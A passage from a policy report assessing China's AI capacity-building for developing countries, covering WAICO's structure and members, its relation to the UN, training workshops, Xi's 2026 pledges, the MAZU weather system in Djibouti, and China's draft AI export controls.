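| Members | States; no public list found | Apparently institutions, such as universities | 38 states have signed |
| Money | No budget of its own | No public figure found | No public figure found |
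| Decisions | No votes | No public rules found | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote |

The network's full name is the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. China takes part in it but does not lead it, at least on paper. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat, Shen Jian, welcomed the network as a future "bridge for Global South cooperation", and that a Fudan University centre is a founding member. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) refers to the network's "member institutions", but a Kenyan member, Joseph Wafula of Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, told Fudan University that Kenya itself also belongs, so the line between institutions and states may not be strict.

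WAICO's agreement makes it "an independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). "Independent" means it is not a UN agency and does not answer to the General Assembly. WAICO's purposes include cooperation and "global governance", so they go beyond training people.

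The treaty's text has appeared in Russia, where Anna Sytnik of the BRICS–Russia Expert Council described it in the newspaper Kommersant (2026). The organization may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. If all 38 signatories voted, 26 could carry a decision over the objections of the other 12, even if China were one of them.

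This protects small members better than the Group of Friends does, and it partly meets the 1978 principle that developing countries keep control. Sytnik nevertheless calls the equality formal, because most states can discuss the rules while a minority owns the models, computing power and data. He asks whether WAICO will turn the South's numbers into technological strength or mainly extend Chinese influence.

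Xinhua lists what the agreement covers, including purposes, structure, decision procedures and membership, but does not mention funding. If China pays for the headquarters, the staff and most of the projects, other members may hesitate to outvote it. A published budget showing contributions from many members would be good evidence against that worry.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Ten of the first 29 signatories are African, including Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. Twelve are Asian, including China, Indonesia and Pakistan. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and Nicaragua. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) gives the regional totals, which match the full list in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* by Vajiram & Ravi, an Indian exam-coaching firm.

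Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By mid-August the total was 38, though the sources consulted do not name the last one. This is a serious coalition for such a new organization, but it includes only part of the global South and some countries outside it. The Group of 77 alone has more than 130 members, and few people would count Russia, Belarus or Serbia as southern countries.

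No major Western power is among the known signatories. The United States, Britain and France had all sent representatives to the Group of Friends, but attending required no commitments. A treaty organization in Shanghai, with Russia and Iran as members, is harder for them to join, even apart from their rivalry with China. They also have other forums to work in. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* cites analysts who describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process.

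India's absence is more awkward for China, because India has a strong claim to speak for the South and is the only one of the first five BRICS countries that did not sign. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, suggests that security concerns and India's alignments may explain the absence, and warns that India could lose influence by staying away. These reasons are informed speculation rather than an official explanation.

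Some governments may also be under pressure to choose between the United States and China. ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. China's position, according to Xinhua, is that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. China's offer is easier to accept for a small state that wants both American chips and Chinese training, as long as Washington does not send the letter.

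### Does WAICO help the UN or compete with it?

China can cite a good deal of evidence that WAICO complements the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's stated priorities start with capacity-building and include support for the UN's development goals. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, quoted in a Xinhua commentary, backs the UN's own dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel on AI. Resolution 78/311 calls on "other international, regional and subregional organizations" to build capacity in developing countries. The UN has little money for this work, so a second body that brought funding would be useful.

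The argument that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) competes with the UN starts from the word "independent". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Governments have a limited number of AI experts to send to meetings, and those who go to Shanghai may do less in New York or Geneva. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO, telling the conference it could become a leading institution "shaping the future of global AI", which is the role China says it wants the UN to have.

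Guterres's endorsement is also limited. In the same speech he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", while WAICO has signatures from about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. However, the G7 has worked on AI rules with far fewer members, and working outside the UN does not by itself undermine the UN.

The two arguments mostly concern different parts of WAICO's mandate. If WAICO provided courses and laboratories, it would do the UN little harm and might ease its workload. But if its members agreed on technical standards among themselves and then defended them as a bloc at the UN, WAICO would rival the UN in setting rules, whatever its charter says about the UN's purposes.

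On 6 November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. Three days later, Xinhua quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesperson saying that China was the first to do so. The spokesperson still described setting up the organization as a future step, so it has not yet had the chance to act.

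## What China has delivered, measured against the UN principles

WAICO had not begun its work by late 2026, so China had delivered mostly training courses, a weather-warning system and AI models that anyone can download. The courses are the easiest of these to check, because China promised to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

### The ten workshops

The Foreign Ministry has its own series of AI workshops. In *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma (2024) welcomed participants to the "inaugural" one in Shanghai in early September 2024. China hosted it jointly with the UN, and nearly 40 countries sent representatives, according to Global Times' *China, UN aim to bridge global AI development gap through capacity building* (2024). The workshop took place three weeks before China made its promise, so it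 is not one of the ten.

China Daily (2025) reported that the next workshop was held at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025. The series had only reached its third workshop by 20 October, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). There were therefore two workshops between the promise and the deadline.

Other parts of the Chinese government also train foreign officials, and the plan did not specify which ministry would hold the ten. Two courses from 2025 might count, though neither was mainly about AI. According to a separate China Daily report (2025), the Beijing-based World Internet Conference ran one on the digital economy with a centre of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The Commerce Ministry helped to organize the other, which was on digital farming (Zhao, 2025).

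Several courses in 2026 were closer to the subject but came too late. The World Internet Conference (2026) held one in Hong Kong on AI and cybersecurity. The Science Ministry backed two more, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Foreign Ministry held another workshop that September, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

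| Date | Course | Participants | One of the ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Foreign Ministry workshop, Shanghai | Nearly 40 countries | No, before the promise |
| May 2025 | Foreign Ministry workshop, Beijing | 37 people, 35 countries | Yes |
| 2025 | Digital economy course | No figure found | Perhaps |
| October 2025 | Foreign Ministry workshop, Shanghai | Over 20 countries | Yes |
| October–November 2025 | Digital farming seminar, Beijing | 27 people, 7 countries | Perhaps |
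| April 2026 | AI and cybersecurity course, Hong Kong | Nearly 40 people, 16 countries and regions | No, too late |
| April 2026 | Science Ministry course, Shanghai | 21 people, 12 countries | No, too late |
| 2026 | Science Ministry course, Shenzhen | About 20 people, 8 countries | No, too late |
| September 2026 | Foreign Ministry workshop, Beijing | 37 countries | No, too late |

On a generous count, four of the ten AI seminars took place on time. The real number may well be higher, since AIBO, the Commerce Ministry's academy for foreign officials, has run more than 2,000 courses since 1998 and China could easily have held six more seminars. A published list would confirm the number.

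Fu gave a different count in May 2026, crediting the Group of Friends with three workshops in China attended by nearly 200 representatives. The Group first met in December 2024, so Fu probably included the Shanghai workshop held before it existed. If so, the two Shanghai workshops would have averaged about 80 people each, since the Beijing workshop had 37. That is possible if governments sent several people, but Fu did not break the figure down.

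### A progress report and its missing numbers

China had an obvious chance to publish a list in October 2026, when it released a progress report on the plan at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new urban area in Hebei province. *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026) puts attendance at nearly 400.

The day after the forum closed, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China had kept its word over the past two years and described the report as a systematic review of results, experience and cases. But Xinhua's account of the briefing gives no figures for workshops, trainees, projects or money. *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), a shorter English account from People's Daily Online, gives none either.

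Guo's summary of the report calls access to technology the starting point and independent development the goal. This is an important change of wording from the 2024 AI Action Plan, which stopped at access and left out self-reliance, the first aim of the Buenos Aires Plan. Two years later, China has adopted something close to that aim, so it is fairer to judge the programme by it.

### Xi's pledges of July 2026

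In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi made three new promises for the next five years. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and deploy MAZU, its AI-based weather-warning system, in 30 countries. It would also set up AI application centres with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the blocs for Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and for Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC). Russia belongs to the first two, so the centres would not serve only developing countries.

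These promises are firmer than most of those in the 2024 plan, because an outsider can check two of the numbers and count the centres. But Xi did not mention a budget or say whether the 5,000 places would be additional to existing courses.

The pledge averages 1,000 places a year, or about seven for each member of the Group of 77. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning presented the September 2026 workshop at Peking University as the first step. If each workshop took 40 people, China would need 25 workshops a year. The Foreign Ministry has held one or two a year in its own series.

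China can easily keep this pledge if other ministries join in. AIBO alone has trained nearly 70,000 people since 1998, an average of about 2,500 a year. China's whole aid programme trained some 33,000 people a year between 2013 and 2018, so the AI places would amount to about 3 percent of that. The pledge is still small relative to the need. Seven trained officials a year could not staff a national laboratory, though they could make a real difference to a ministry writing its first AI policy.

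Building a domestic AI industry costs far more than this. Yao and colleagues report that Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais, about US$4 billion, in AI over four years. That is as much as China has pledged to its Global Development and South–South Cooperation Fund since 2015, for all purposes and all countries.

The English and Chinese versions of Xi's speech also differ on the six centres. In the English version, China will develop them "with" the regional groupings. The Chinese version uses *mianxiang* ("for" or "aimed at"), the same word it uses for the training places. A centre built with the African Union could have African directors and an African research agenda, which one built for it might lack. Xi did not say who would own or run the centres.

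### MAZU in Djibouti

Xinhua reports that China formally handed over MAZU Djibouti 2.0 during the July conference. The name suggests that an earlier version existed and that the developers adapted the system to the country. The handover is more than a promise, and Djibouti, as a coastal state, has good reason to want better storm and flood warnings.

Xinhua reports the handover in one sentence, without saying who asked for the system, who pays for it, who holds the data or who can maintain it. The answers matter because different countries could control different steps of a warning system. Weather stations and satellites supply readings, a model turns them into a forecast, a forecaster decides whether to issue an alert, and the alert has to reach people by phone or radio. Djibouti could control the last two steps while depending entirely on China for the model.

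If the model runs on servers in China, Djibouti needs a reliable connection and continued goodwill, but few engineers of its own. If it runs in Djibouti, the weather service has more control but must pay for hardware, electricity and staff. A small country might sensibly choose the Chinese servers. That arrangement would satisfy the UN principles more easily if Djibouti had made the choice itself and could reverse it later.

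China Daily reported that at the May 2025 workshop, Zambia's ambassador Milambo praised China's help with weather warnings and farming and called the partnership a model of South–South cooperation. A guest was unlikely to criticize the host, so the praise does not prove that the help worked. But a useful weather warning benefits the country that receives it, even if that country could not rebuild the system that produced it.

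### The five tests

Self-reliance is difficult to achieve with a course that lasts a week or two. In the Science Ministry's Shanghai course, 18 lecturers spoke to 21 participants on subjects that included steelmaking, health care, seismic exploration and AI standards. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, several participants regarded the course as a starting point and wanted joint research with Chinese institutions, which is a modest and believable result. In the Shenzhen course, participants worked in groups on industrial uses of AI for their own countries, which is closer to what the 1978 delegates wanted. Neither account covers what participants did after they returned home.

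Some Chinese officials and academics make the same criticism of short courses. At the September 2026 workshop, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that capacity-building should help countries develop AI on their own rather than be "unilateral provision", according to Global Times. Yao and colleagues write that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, getting access to platforms and "short-term training" to include local computing power, data governance and models for languages with little digital text. By their standard, most of what China has demonstrably delivered is only a first step.

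The evidence on sovereignty and non-interference is more favourable to China. No political conditions appear in the accounts of the courses or of MAZU, and Guo promised respect for every country's "digital sovereignty". The courses do include some politics. In Shanghai, a dean from a school of Marxism lectured on AI and China's model of governance, and a company executive spoke on "information management in the AI era". The title of the executive's talk could cover anything from filtering spam to monitoring what citizens write online.

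A common worry about Chinese technology abroad is that it helps governments watch their citizens. Two lecture titles and a course partly run by China's internet regulator are weak evidence for this. Teaching officials how China governs AI is not interference, since they can ignore the advice, but a government that already wants tighter control of the internet may find the advice useful.

China does worst on sharing control of decisions. One Chinese ministry hosted the Shanghai course, a second guided it and a Chinese internet body organized it. China also set the number of training places and chose the weather system to promote. It presumably pays for most of this, which meets the funding half of the 1978 rule if China counts as a developing country, but not the half on shared control. The Group of Friends' questionnaire gave its members a way to ask for something different. The workshop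 that Fu announced for May 2026 in Zhejiang, with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs as a partner, would have given the UN a share in the planning.

Loan terms would be important evidence of who has control, because a lender can require the borrower to buy Chinese equipment or keep the contract secret. No announcement about the courses, the centres or MAZU mentions a loan. The concern largely disappears if China pays for the six centres with grants, but if it lends for data centres and chips, borrowers will need to see the interest rate, the collateral and the rules for choosing suppliers.

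The test of local expertise is also hard for China to pass with courses held in China. Every lecturer named in the center's account of the Shanghai course works for a Chinese institution or company, including the phone maker OPPO, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the AI company MiniMax. Participants also visited the payments company Ant Group. This is not improper, and engineers who build AI products often know more about them than professors do, but the companies also met officials who may later advise on what their governments buy. China could hold more courses abroad with local teachers, since AIBO already offers training outside China and online.

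China most easily meets the remaining principle, that cooperation within the South should not replace what developed countries owe. A programme of 1,000 places a year is too small to give richer countries an excuse to withdraw their own support. In a July 2025 report on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building, the United Nations Secretary-General warned that countries without such help might only consume AI designed elsewhere or supply resources for it. China's courses provide a small part of the help these countries need.

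### Open models and the draft export controls

China's most important contribution to self-reliance may be the open-weight models that several of its companies release. Anyone can download, run and adapt the trained parameters of these models. A government that installs one on its own servers does not have to send data to China, and the developer cannot switch it off. This addresses much of the concern about surveillance and dependence, at least for the model itself. If a government uses a Chinese cloud service instead, its data passes through the provider's computers and the provider can change the terms.

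Malaysia has gone furthest in Yao and colleagues' account. The Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open models from DeepSeek. A national laboratory has adapted open models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, to keep control of data within the country. The Fudan team calls the result "sovereign", which is partly right because Malaysian engineers can study and change the models, but they still need a supplier for new chips.

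Malaysia is also much better placed than most developing countries to use a free downloadable model. A ministry without suitable computers or engineers would probably have to rent the same model from a cloud company. In its July 2026 action plan, China's main economic planning agency proposed both open-source communities and better access to computing power (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The offer of computing power may matter more to poorer countries.

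Recipients also have alternatives. India is developing its own AI platform and data sets covering more than 22 Indian languages. A government can combine an Indian language tool with a Chinese model and American chips if its suppliers allow it. A country is most likely to depend on China if it buys the chips, cloud service, model and training together from Chinese providers and has no staff who could replace any of them.

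On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk newsletter, 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

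Ten days after the draft appeared, Guo said that every country has the right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". The two positions are compatible if the final list is narrow, and preventing misuse of powerful models is a reasonable aim. But the draft awkwardly covers the deployment of restricted models overseas while leaving out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign ministry could therefore rent access to a restricted Chinese model without a licence, but installing it on the ministry's own servers would require one.

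This favours access over independence, whereas China's progress report puts independence first. Writing about competition between great powers, Yao and colleagues had warned in July that export controls can narrow smaller countries' choices and make cooperation more expensive. Their warning applies to Beijing's controls as much as to Washington's.

The exemption protects what countries already have. The Malaysian laboratory can keep using and adapting the Z.ai models that are public now. Its access to later models will depend on whether Z.ai keeps releasing them openly and, for any covered by the final list, whether the Chinese government grants a licence.
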